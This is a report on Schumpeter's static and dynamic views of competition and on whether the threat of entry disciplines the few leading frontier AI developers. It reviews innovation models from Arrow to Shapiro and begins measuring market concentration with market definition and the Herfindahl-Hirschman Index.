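# Does the threat of entry justify tolerating a few leading AI developers? Schumpeter's static and dynamic views of competition

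## What Schumpeter argued and why it is applied to AI

A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 few firms do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by Meta and a handful of Chinese companies. Competition regulators, who enforce the laws against monopoly and collusion (called antitrust law in the US), have to decide whether having so few firms is a problem in itself. Safety researchers have to decide this too, because the number of firms and how closely they compete may affect how carefully each of them works.

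The leading AI developers may have to behave well, even while they have few competitors, if a new or growing rival could take their customers. This pressure is called the threat of entry. The best-known case for relying on it comes from Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (third edition, 1950), first published in 1942.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis judges competition by prices, market shares and the number of firms at one moment, while dynamic analysis judges it by innovation, entry and the displacement of leaders over time. For example, an economist using static analysis to study the camera film market in the 1980s would count the brands, compare the price of a roll with the cost of making it, and might conclude that Kodak faced too little competition. An economist using dynamic analysis would look for technologies that could replace film, as digital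 cameras eventually did.

Giorgio Castiglia uses Kodak to support the dynamic view in *Rethinking Antitrust*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. He writes that Kodak, once thought of as a monopolist, became obsolete because it would not invest in products that might take sales from its own profitable lines. The example supports the dynamic view only in part, because new technology did displace Kodak, but on this account the prospect of displacement had not made it innovate beforehand. For that prospect to protect customers while a company still leads, it has to change how the company behaves.

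An analysis can cover a long period and still be static. Castiglia points out that an economist who compares prices before and after a merger is doing static work if the comparison takes the technology as given. He favors the dynamic view, but says enforcers should investigate a firm as a possible monopolist if it keeps high profits and a high market share for a long period, fails to innovate, and is still safe from entry.

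### Creative destruction and the threat of it

Schumpeter argued that capitalism is always changing. New goods, production methods, markets and ways of organising a business keep destroying the existing economic structure from within and replacing it. He called this process creative destruction and argued that it has to be judged over "decades or centuries", not at a single date. A system that makes the best use of its possibilities at every moment may still lose in the long run to one that never does, because the second system's apparent waste may be necessary for faster growth.

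Schumpeter criticised the economists and government commissions of his day, who saw a few big firms keeping prices high and output low, and analysed the situation as if it had no past or future. The historian Thomas McCraw, in *The Creative Destroyer*, a review essay on the book, traces much of this to the 1930s, when Roosevelt's New Deal officials were attacking big business.

Schumpeter thought price competition between firms that make similar products in similar ways mattered much less than competition from "the new commodity, the new technology, the new source of supply". The second kind threatens a firm's existence and not just its margins. He compared the difference in force to that between bombarding a door and pushing at it.

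Schumpeter's example is a neighbourhood of small shops that compete on service and avoid undercutting each other. When more shops open, each sells too little to live on. The owners tacitly raise prices, sales fall further, and entry has left customers worse off. Schumpeter accepted that such cases occur, but he thought them marginal and short-lived, because the competition that matters in retailing comes from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets. A count of firms can therefore overstate or understate competition. In AI, a company with a much cheaper way of training models could greatly change the competition its rivals face, while another company selling a copy of last year's model at last year's price would add little.

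The case for tolerating a few leaders rests on Schumpeter's next claim, that this kind of competition works even when it is only a threat: "It disciplines before it attacks." A leader who believes that high prices or stale products will attract a rival with something better has a reason to keep improving and to restrain its prices now, even if no rival is in sight. Government investigators who look for actual competitors will find none, and will dismiss the executive's complaints about competition as play-acting.

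Schumpeter's main illustration is the American car industry, where three firms held more than 80 per cent of sales after a brutal shake-out. They refrained from certain aggressive moves against each other, but he thought they were still under pressure because new competitors would enter if they stopped improving quality or tried to combine into a monopoly. He doubted that perfect competition would have given the public better or cheaper cars over those fifteen or so years. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, uses the same three companies as a warning, because they offered limited choice, innovated along similar paths and made models that looked alike. The two writers agree on the number of firms but disagree about what an industry with more of them would have produced, which market shares cannot show.

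### Why high barriers are part of the argument

One objection is that training a frontier model costs so much that hardly anyone can threaten the leaders. Schumpeter answered the general form of this objection by arguing that firms will not invest amid rapid and unpredictable change without some protection. Most economists accept patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts as normal protection. He saw no difference in principle between these and many practices that economists condemn, such as setting prices high enough to recover the investment quickly. He thought such restrictions could speed up progress, just as brakes allow cars to be driven faster.

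Schumpeter counted heavy capital requirements among these protections. He argued that many of the largest plans would never start unless the planners knew from the outset that the capital required, or a lack of experience, would discourage competitors for a while. Perfectly free entry into a new field "may make it impossible to enter it at all". On this view, the expense of entry is part of why developers invest in frontier AI, since nobody would pay for a training run if ten rivals could match the result a month later.

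So a high barrier does not refute Schumpeter, but it creates a tension in his argument, because the barrier that makes the investment worthwhile also weakens the threat that is supposed to discipline the investor. He resolves this mostly by considering what happens over time. Protection gives a firm "time and space for further developments", and outside the public utilities a single seller can keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. Applying this to AI requires knowing how long the protection lasts and how far a leader can exploit it in the meantime. Those are questions of fact about an industry that did not exist when Schumpeter wrote, so his book does not contain the answers.

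### The limits Schumpeter set

People who cite Schumpeter's argument often leave out its qualifications. He says the threat of competition will, in the long run, enforce behaviour close to the competitive pattern "in many cases, though not in all". In a footnote, he gives the exception of small shopkeepers, whom the threat of the supermarket does not discipline because their costs prevent them from ever adopting its methods. The threat can therefore discipline a leading firm only if that firm is able to respond. The big AI developers, with their money and research staff, are probably better able to respond than most firms.

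Schumpeter's argument also does not excuse every restrictive practice. He conceded that many such practices do the long-run damage that critics attribute to all of them. Where firms form an ordinary cartel and their methods do not improve as a result, the textbook conclusion about high prices and low output "comes into its own again". He thought a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. He wrote that his argument "does not amount to a case against state regulation", though it does rule out indiscriminate trust-busting. He considered sensible regulation an extremely delicate task and doubted that every agency was competent to manage it. McCraw adds that Schumpeter never advanced a programme of economic reform and thought it dangerous for economists to prescribe general recipes.

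Two further limits of Schumpeter's argument matter more for AI than they did for cars. First, he measured performance by the long-run growth of total output, and he insisted that his case could change only the appraisal of economic performance, not moral judgement. A market with falling prices and rapid improvement could pass his test even as its products became more dangerous, so safety needs a separate argument. Second, he judged performance over decades. That is hard to do for an industry whose main products are a few years old, and it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the decisive events within the next few years.

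A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI dominance was no cause for worry as long as entry was allowed, because Schumpeter had said that "There is no such thing as a permanent monopoly" (openparliament.ca). Schumpeter actually made a weaker claim, that long-run monopoly is very rare unless public authority supports it.

### The leading developers in December 2026

Which firm leads depends on the ranking. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a single score that combines tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general knowledge. On 17 November the index placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, produces a different order. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from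 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported Google's models in Arena's first three places for the week of 16 to 22 November, with Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra third on the test-based index in early November but thirty-sixth on Arena. A model can therefore overtake a rival on one list without doing so on the other, and neither list measures market share.

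The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Several of their models are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a 1.56-terabyte file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It scored 46 in Souissi's survey, and DeepSeek's best open model scored 33. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, on which the best closed model led Kimi by 12 points. The lead was 3 points on the old version, though the change of tests may explain some of the increase.

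### Training, tokens and barriers to entry

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Developers then refine it for particular kinds of work in a stage called post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly the source of improvements. The calculation involved is called training compute, and according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> elementary arithmetic operations.

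Most of what a developer spends on a training run is a sunk cost, meaning the developer cannot recover it by leaving the market. It can resell its chips, but not the months of computation that went into a model nobody wants. A newcomer has to risk this money before it knows whether customers will switch. The established firm has already spent the money and can, if it has to, cut prices towards the cost of running the model.

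Those prices are usually per token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes as one unit. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens a customer sends to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million the model produces. A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages, based on the conversion in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry, and the disagreement affects whether training costs qualify. The encyclopedia article *Barriers to entry* quotes the two most relevant definitions. Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers persistently raise prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it as a cost that a firm seeking to enter must bear and that firms already in the industry do not. If every developer, old or new, must pay the same huge sum to train a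 frontier model, and that sum keeps newcomers away while the leaders earn high profits, Bain would call it a barrier but Stigler would not, since the leaders paid it too. Truth on the Market's *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (2023) makes the same point about economies of scale, which may be a barrier under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's if the entrant has access to the same technology.

American courts have differed on what counts as a barrier. In *Southern Pacific v. AT&T* (1984), an appeals court treated the large capital outlay required as a barrier, while in *Ball Memorial Hospital* (1986) another applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance market at issue. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about training costs and still disagree about whether a barrier exists. Bain's broad definition suits Schumpeter's question better, because a leader fears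 entry less whenever entry is unattractive, even if existing firms once faced the same costs. The rest of this report uses "barrier to entry" in Bain's sense.

### Who applies the argument to AI

Castiglia applies Schumpeter to AI, citing the threat that OpenAI and Anthropic pose to Google's search business. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, invokes him to put the burden of proof on those who want to block deals, though Schumpeter does not make that argument in his text. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage. Korinek and Vipra, by contrast, warn that the market may tip towards a dominant firm and that companies may extend their power by owning several stages of the supply chain. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* argues that it is far easier to keep a market contestable, so that a rival with a better offer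 can win profitable sales, than to restore contestability later.

People who worry about concentration in AI can share Schumpeter's focus on whether entrants can challenge the leaders over time. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* treats this as the critical issue and still finds serious structural risks.

This report starts with when a threat of entry disciplines a leader, drawing on formal models of innovation. It then covers measurements of concentration, entry, overtaking and prices, followed by whether compute, data and self-improving AI keep rivals out and whether the leaders can block rivals or buy them. Those findings are needed to address the remaining questions of whether more rivals would make frontier AI safer, what the law requires of anyone who relies on future entry, and whether to tolerate a few leaders, watch them or intervene.

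## When a threat of entry disciplines a leader

Schumpeter claimed that competition disciplines a leader even while it is only a threat, but he did not say precisely when. Economists have since tried to work this out with mathematical models of firms that decide whether to innovate, enter a market or cut prices. The models give conflicting results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what an entrant would win, what the leader would lose and how quickly each can act. A regulator can compare those assumptions with the facts of the AI industry.

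### A monopolist with nobody to fear

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how much a monopolist gains from an invention when no other firm can invent. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 a year and a new technology would raise this to 150, a gain of 50. An outsider who earns nothing in the industry, and whose invention would win the whole market, would gain all 150. If the research costs the equivalent of 80 a year, only the outsider will pay for it. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already earns.

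Arrow proved his result for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce, and showed that it holds even when the saving is small enough that the old method still limits what the inventor can charge. Suppose a product costs $60 to make and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist charges $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, a gain of $225. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and customers buy 40 units, so an outside inventor can collect a royalty of $10 on each and earn $400. The outsider gains more because the saving applies to more units.

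The result is weaker for new products, which matter more in AI. Gilbert's (2006) survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that a monopolist can sell the old and new products side by side and charge more to the customers who most want the new one, while a newcomer has only the new product to sell. *Product Innovation Incentives: Monopoly vs. Competition* likewise finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the new product is of higher quality than the old. Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely to give the stronger incentive to innovate if firms already compete hard over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete.

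Arrow also used "monopoly" to mean a market with barriers to entry, which is narrower than his critics sometimes suppose. He classed a temporary monopoly that leaves other firms free to enter with their own inventions as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". His argument is therefore about leaders protected from entry, not the threatened leaders Schumpeter described. Google's search business is closer to Arrow's case than most of the AI industry is, because an answer from an AI model may replace a search that carries advertisements. But Google still builds some of the leading models, so the replacement effect cannot be the only influence on its decisions.

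### Innovating first to keep a rival out

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reversed Arrow's conclusion by changing one assumption. They let a rival invent too, and assumed that whichever firm spends more on research wins a patent on the new technology. If the numbers are the same as in Arrow's case, but the old product can still compete with the new one when the rival wins, the incumbent would earn 150 by winning the patent and 30 by losing it. Winning is therefore worth 120 to the incumbent. The rival would earn 60 by winning, so it will spend at most 60, and the incumbent will outbid it.

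The incumbent is willing to pay more because competition reduces total profit. One firm selling the new technology earns 150, while two competing firms earn 90 between them. The incumbent no longer has this reason to pay more if the invention is what Gilbert calls drastic, meaning so much better that the old technology no longer limits its price.

| Situation | Incumbent's profit if it innovates | Incumbent's profit if it does not | Incumbent's gain | Rival's gain from winning |
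|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival can invent | 150 | 100 | 50 | none |
| A rival will invent, and the old product still competes | 150 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| A rival will invent, and the old product becomes worthless | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

This is the best formal support for Schumpeter's claim about threats. The rival never enters, but the threat of its entry raises the incumbent's gain from innovating from 50 to 120. Customers still buy from a monopolist, so the threat speeds up innovation without holding down the price. The firm that wins may not be the better innovator. Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly" argues that a monopolist that is inefficient at research can outspend more efficient rivals, according to RAND's summary of a comment on the paper.

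According to Gilbert, the result requires that the highest spender win with near certainty, that the patent block every other route into the market, and that the incumbent face no competition in the old technology. The entrant must also be unable to win the patent and then bargain with the incumbent over exclusive rights. Most of these assumptions fit frontier AI badly. No patent stops a rival from training its own model, and several leaders already compete. Gilbert also reports that when there are many similar incumbents, a newcomer can value a small improvement more than any of them does, because keeping the newcomer out would protect all of them and no single firm wants to pay for that.

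### When research might fail

Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that the winner is certain. Spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in any given month, but does not guarantee that it gets there first. For a drastic invention, this restores Arrow's result. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until someone succeeds, so it has less reason than the challenger to speed up the discovery.

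A simplified calculation, which ignores timing, shows how the size of the threat matters. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will invent if the incumbent does not. The incumbent's gain from inventing is 50 + 70*q* if the old product can still compete and 50 + 100*q* if it becomes worthless. In the first case the rival's gain is 60, so the incumbent gains more than the rival once *q* exceeds one in seven. In the second case the rival's gain is 150, and the incumbent gains less than that unless the rival is certain to succeed. Because a weak threat changes the leader's incentives much less than a strong one, it is not enough to show that entry is possible.

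Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (1985) extended the analysis to a series of inventions, each better than the last. The leader holds a monopoly until a challenger displaces it, much as Schumpeter described. This can happen even if the leader spends more on research than any single rival. Gilbert gives the example of an incumbent that spends twice as much on research as each of eight challengers. If all nine are equally good at research, the incumbent has only a 20 per cent chance of making the next discovery.

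In these models, firms that spend equally have equal chances of success, however much either has already learned. If knowledge accumulates and enough of it guarantees success, a follower who falls too far behind can only lose, so it gives up and the leader can relax. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) finds that a follower keeps competing only if it has some way to jump ahead. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on what it already knows while the follower spends more and catches up. Whether a leader in AI still has a rival to fear therefore depends partly on whether a new idea can make up for less experience.

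*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) examines why established hard disk manufacturers adopted 3.5-inch drives later than entrants did. It covers 1981 to 1998, as computer makers moved from 5.25-inch drives to the smaller ones. Igami estimated how far the new drives took sales from the old, what each type of firm had to spend to switch, and how much a firm gained by moving before its rivals. He then simulated the industry with firms ignoring each of these considerations in turn. Fear of losing sales of their older drives explained at least 51 per cent of the incumbents' delay. They moved late even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt entrants and could innovate more cheaply. This is evidence against assuming that a visible threat of entry is enough to make a leader innovate promptly, although it comes from one industry and one change of technology.

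Pre-emption can also be wasteful when it occurs. In a preliminary paper on "killer innovation", Bao and Eeckhout (2023) estimate that large firms spend too much on innovation to keep others out, while small firms spend too little or never enter. They put the resulting loss at more than 15 per cent of aggregate output in 2019. In their simulations, a 10 per cent subsidy for entrants does harm because it attracts inefficient ones. A 10 per cent tax on incumbents' profits raises welfare by 5.3 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on the model, but they give reason not to treat a leader's large research budget as proof that competition is working well.

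### When potential entry holds prices down

A different theory concerns the price of existing products. William Baumol set it out in *Contestable Markets* (1982) and in a book with John Panzar and Robert Willig the same year. Suppose one airline serves a route and charges $200 for a seat that costs it $120. Another airline can lease a plane, sell seats at a profit for $180, and move the plane to another route without a loss when the first airline cuts its fare. If the first airline expects this, it will charge close to $120 from the start, so the price is competitive even though one firm has the whole market.

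This hit-and-run entry requires a firm that is ready to enter with costs as low as the incumbent's, can make its money before the incumbent responds, and can leave without losing its investment. Baumol and Lee, in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, define a perfectly contestable market as one where entry and exit cost nothing, and they offer it as a standard for ideal behaviour. Few real markets meet that standard, so it matters how quickly the threat of entry loses its effect as a market moves away from it.

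If entry requires sunk costs and the incumbent can respond quickly, the threat of entry can fail to restrain prices at all. Suppose an entrant has to sink $10 million and would earn $1 million a week at the incumbent's current prices, so it needs ten weeks at those prices to recover its investment. An incumbent that can change its prices overnight may keep them high for years and cut them only when somebody enters. A sensible entrant will foresee this and stay away, because its earnings depend on the price after entry. Long contracts can help the entrant, because customers who have signed up for a year cannot all leave when the incumbent offers a discount.

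Frontier AI is far from a perfectly contestable market, because training costs are sunk and a developer can change its token prices in a day. A firm that has not yet trained a competitive model therefore puts little pressure on today's frontier prices, while one that already has such a model can undercut them at once. The theory fits selling access to open-weight models fairly well, because a company can download the model, rent chips and stop renting them if the price falls. That should hold down the price of whatever open-weight models can do, but not the price of abilities that only the closed leaders offer.

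### Rivalry and the inverted U

Schumpeter's admirers often cite another result, that moderate competition produces more innovation than either very little or a great deal. A graph of innovation against competition then looks like an upside-down U. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported this pattern in 2005. They measured competition by the gap between price and cost, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited more often by later patents.

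Their explanation uses an industry with two firms that sell the same product and either have equal costs or have one firm a step ahead. When the firms are level, fierce competition leaves each with little profit, so both try hard to get ahead. When one is behind, fierce competition discourages it from catching up, because doing so would only bring it into a price war. Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, explains why total research first rises and then falls as competition increases. When competition is weak, level firms do little research and tend to stay level, so more competition would increase research in most industries. Intense competition soon separates level firms, and the laggards then make little effort to catch up, so in most industries more competition would reduce research.

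Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, is skeptical of how people use this curve. He writes that the inverted U relating market concentration to innovation has not held up well once researchers account for differences in technological opportunity and for the effect of innovation on concentration itself. He notes that the 2005 study used very broad industry categories, far larger than the markets regulators examine, and that an earlier study by Stephen Nickell found faster productivity growth where firms had more competitors. He also points out that in the model, no third firm can enter, the laggard cannot overtake the leader in one jump or make a different product, and the leader gains nothing from extending its lead.

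The first of these omissions matters most here, because a model with no entrants cannot show whether a threat of entry disciplines existing firms. Its two forces are still useful for thinking about existing developers, since firms that are close together have a reason to pull ahead, and one far behind may decide that catching up is not worth the money. Regulators cannot derive an ideal number of companies from either force.

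### Growth through successive monopolies

Entry is central to the growth model that Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, for which they shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr. In the model, a firm invents a better product and becomes a monopolist. The prospect of monopoly profits motivates the research, and the profits last until another firm invents something better. The economy grows as each new monopolist replaces the previous one.

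This model comes closer to Schumpeter than any other here, but it supports a slightly different claim, that progress comes from actually replacing the leader rather than from the threat of entry. In its basic version, the incumbent does no research, for the reason Arrow gave, and outsiders make every advance. If entrants stopped arriving, the leader would not do research out of caution.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues for building competition policy on this framework in *Contestability matters more than concentration* (2025), an article in the newsletter Economic Forces. He writes that high concentration may mean that the best innovator won or that barriers kept others out, and that one cannot tell which from market shares. He cites evidence that productivity grows faster in industries where more firms close and more jobs disappear. He also cites an estimate by David Baqaee and Emmanuel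 Farhi that about half of American productivity growth from 1997 to 2015 came from labour and capital moving to more productive firms. This evidence supports the view that turnover matters across an economy, but it doesn't show that the threat of entry disciplined any particular leader.

The economists accept the model of creative destruction but disagree about whether large firms are obstructing it, and so about what it implies for policy. Aghion and Howitt have blamed dominant "superstar" firms for part of the American productivity slowdown, which would favour stricter enforcement. Albrecht cites his work with Ryan Decker, which found no correlation between the industries where the gap between prices and costs grew and those where business turnover fell, though he admits that he may be giving too much weight to his own research.

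Albrecht also warns against requiring a change of leader as evidence of competition. Google has led search for two decades, and he thinks it may have done so by continuing to improve. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* gives theoretical support for this possibility. If the incumbent can commit to its research spending first and anyone may then enter the race, outsiders keep entering until they can expect no profit from doing so. The incumbent's old profits will end at about the same time whatever it does, so it has no reason to delay innovation, and it invests more than any outsider. On these assumptions, a lasting leader is a sign of open competition, and constant changes of leader suggest a hidden barrier. The result depends on the incumbent moving first, so it cannot establish that any real company faces open competition, but it does show that turnover alone is weak evidence in either direction.

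### What an entrant needs to earn

All of these arguments assume that someone would enter if the leader became complacent. Whether they would is partly a matter of arithmetic. Ignoring interest, a firm that cares only about profit should enter if

probability of success × yearly profit × years of advantage > sunk cost.

In a hypothetical example, a newcomer must make an unrecoverable investment of $10 billion in research and training, has a 0.5 chance of producing a competitive model, and would earn $3 billion a year if it succeeded. Its expected profit is $1.5 billion a year, so its advantage must last about 6.7 years for it to break even. If its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the advantage must last about 11.5 years, because later profits are worth less to them.

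The yearly profit in this formula is what the entrant would earn after the leaders had responded. They may cut prices, release a better model or copy whatever made the entrant's model attractive. The leaders' current high profits are therefore only a rough guide to what an entrant can expect. A leader known for responding aggressively can keep out rivals who would have done well at current prices.

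The faster leaders are replaced, the higher the annual profits a challenger needs to justify entering, which complicates treating rapid turnover as proof of competition. If a new leader emerges every year, an entrant can expect its advantage to last only one year. With the numbers above, it would need to earn $20 billion in that year to break even. If the advantage lasted six months, it would need profits at a rate of $40 billion a year. Similarly, in Aghion and Howitt's model, the expected arrival of the next invention lowers the value of the current one.

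The formula is too strict in some respects. A developer that loses first place may keep selling its model, and what it learned may make its next one cheaper to build. Some of its investors may be paying for a position in the industry over ten years rather than for a single model. Short product lives also don't always keep firms out. Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021), who study investment under creative destruction, find that a monopolist facing a shorter project life invests the same amount but waits longer for good conditions. If the opportunity to invest may also expire, the firm invests earlier and spends less. In AI, where a firm that waits may find the opportunity gone, short-lived leads could produce hurried entry on a smaller scale.

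A leader's position is also less fragile than the count of years suggests if it can keep its place by improving. The threat of entry disciplines a leader best when the leader will keep its customers if, and only if, it keeps improving. An entrant can then hope for a long advantage, provided it too keeps improving. A leader that would be displaced whatever it did might as well collect its profits while they lasted.

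A leader may also respond by making entry harder. Katz and Shelanski argue in *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets* that practices which exclude rivals can make innovation less profitable for entrants and stop the cycle that Schumpeter described. They are answering the argument that allowing such practices creates a larger prize, which attracts more research into displacing the incumbent. In the formula, exclusion may lengthen the winner's advantage, but it lowers the newcomer's chance of success and its early profits. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston modelled one such practice, contracts that commit customers to buy only from the incumbent. Whinston reports that, fairly generally, allowing these contracts reduced innovation. The contracts hurt a newcomer when it enters, and it can use them itself only later, if it becomes the incumbent.

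### Shapiro's three principles

Shapiro thinks the disagreement between Arrow and Schumpeter is largely a misunderstanding. He takes Arrow's principle to be that competition in the product market spurs innovation, and Schumpeter's to be that the prospect of market power and large scale spurs it. These can both be true, because Arrow was concerned with what a firm earns without the invention and Schumpeter with what it earns afterwards. Whinston makes the same distinction in terms of timing, saying that competition before an innovation encourages it by making the firm's existing position less comfortable, while competition afterwards discourages it by reducing the reward.

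Shapiro replaces the two slogans with three principles, none of which refers to the number of firms. Contestability is the extent to which a firm can win or protect profitable sales by offering customers more value. Shapiro uses the word more broadly than Baumol, allowing for sunk costs and better products. Appropriability is how much of an innovation's value the innovator can keep, which falls if rivals copy it quickly. Synergies are the gains from combining complementary assets, such as a research laboratory and the sales network that brings its discoveries to customers. The first two principles affect a firm's incentive to innovate, and the third affects its ability to do so.

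Shapiro expresses the incentive as a short formula. Let *X* be the number of units a firm sells and *M* its profit on each, with a subscript 0 for the case where it does not innovate. The gain from innovating is

*X*₀Δ*M* + *M*₀Δ*X* + Δ*M*Δ*X*,

where Δ*M* and Δ*X* are the increases in profit per unit and in sales. Suppose a developer would have 10 million subscribers without a new model and earn $5 a month from each, and with it would have 14 million and earn $6. It gains $10 million a month from the higher margin on existing subscribers, $20 million from the extra subscribers at the old margin, and $4 million from the extra margin on the extra subscribers, for a total of $34 million.

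*X*₀ is what the firm would sell if it failed to innovate while its rivals went ahead, and the threat of entry matters because it can lower that figure. If the developer would keep its 10 million subscribers whatever it did, it can gain only 4 million by innovating, but it stands to gain 8 million if a rival's new model would otherwise leave it with 6 million. But if customers find it hard to switch, they will stay with the leader even when something better appears, and the threat has little effect however many rivals there are.

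Appropriability is a particular problem in AI because nobody has an exclusive right to a given level of capability. Gilbert describes models in which several firms can independently develop the same cheaper process. As the number of firms grows, each has less output to apply its discovery to, so each improves less, while the industry as a whole may spend more. If five firms each pay $10 billion to learn the same thing, four of those payments duplicate the first. But Gilbert also notes that separate firms explore a greater variety of ideas. Intel, by contrast, tried to develop two kinds of processor design at once and abandoned one because it found doing both too difficult. Extra AI developers are therefore worth more if they try different methods than if they repeat the leader's training run.

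To support his view, Shapiro cites a review by Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz in which nearly all the studies found that more competition raised an industry's productivity. He also cites Chad Syverson's work on concrete producers, whose average productivity was higher where more of them were close together. This is good evidence that competitive pressure makes firms more efficient, but it is less direct evidence about discoveries at the frontier, because Shapiro counts the adoption of better existing practices as innovation. A concrete company copying its neighbour's methods faces a very different decision from an AI laboratory considering whether to risk billions on a new kind of model.

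Whinston agrees with Shapiro that narrower questions can have clear answers even though the relationship between competition and innovation is complicated. He illustrates this with a simulated industry by Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire, in which three or four firms are usually active and others may enter. When all the firms merge, including every potential entrant, the benefit to consumers falls from 301 to 115 and innovation drops sharply. A rule that limits any firm to 65 per cent of the market also leaves consumers worse off.

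Shapiro's main application is to mergers between close research rivals, a matter for the legal test later in this report. His principles do not give a threshold for the number of AI developers, or say how to weigh them when they conflict. Faster copying, for instance, can give customers more alternatives today and reduce the reward for tomorrow's invention. They do direct attention to the right facts, and together with the earlier models they imply that a threat of entry will discipline a leading developer only under these conditions:

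1. At least one rival or newcomer has the people, computing power and money to produce something that customers would prefer. It need not sell anything yet, but the leader must think its chance of success is more than remote.
2. Enough customers would switch to a better or cheaper offer to cost the leader profitable sales.
3. The challenger can expect to recover its sunk costs after the leader has responded, which depends on how long its advantage would last and how quickly others could copy it.
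4. The leader can protect its position by improving its product or lowering its price, and would lose less by doing so than by waiting.
5. The leader cannot remove the threat more cheaply by cutting off the challenger's supplies, tying up its customers or buying it.
6. The challenger can arrive soon enough to limit the harm that a regulator is worried about. For high prices a delay of two years may be tolerable, since customers can recover, but some safety failures would be irreversible.

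## Measuring how concentrated frontier AI is now

The argument for tolerating a few leading developers accepts that they are few but disputes what follows from that, so anyone judging it first needs a careful static measurement of concentration. The largest firm and its share depend on what is counted. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon led cloud computing with 26 per cent, Anthropic led business spending on models with 55 per cent, and OpenAI led chatbot use with 81 per cent.

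### Defining the market

A regulator has to define a market before calculating each company's share of it. The usual method is to imagine a single company that controls all the products in a proposed market and raises their prices by about 5 per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include those products.

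Suppose one company owned every closed frontier model, charged $10 per million tokens and paid $4 to produce them. Raising the price to $10.50 would increase its margin from $6 to $6.50, so the increase would reduce its profit if sales fell by more than about 7.7 per cent. If customers would move that much work to open-weight models, those models belong in the market too. If the tokens cost $1 to produce, a 5.3 per cent fall in sales would be enough to make the increase unprofitable.

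Most published figures are calculated without this test and treat one layer of the industry as the market. These layers include chips, where Nvidia is the best-known seller, cloud computing, access to models for businesses, and consumer assistants such as ChatGPT. Model development is harder to treat as a market because developers mostly train models for themselves and sell access afterwards. One can compare how much they spend on training, but that measures their effort rather than their sales.

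Capability is not a market share at all. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked at an earlier version of the Arena rankings, in which OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's 1,303. If Δ is the gap between two scores, the chance that the higher-ranked model wins a user's vote is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>),

which gives 55.3 per cent for a gap of 37 points. An edge that small could bring its owner most of the sales or hardly any extra, depending on prices, habits and distribution. Four developers were close together on that list, yet OpenAI had a large lead in users and revenue.

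### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If five firms have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750. Eight equal firms have an index of 1,250, and a monopolist has 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index. For the five-firm market this is about 3.6, which is less than five because squaring gives larger firms more weight.

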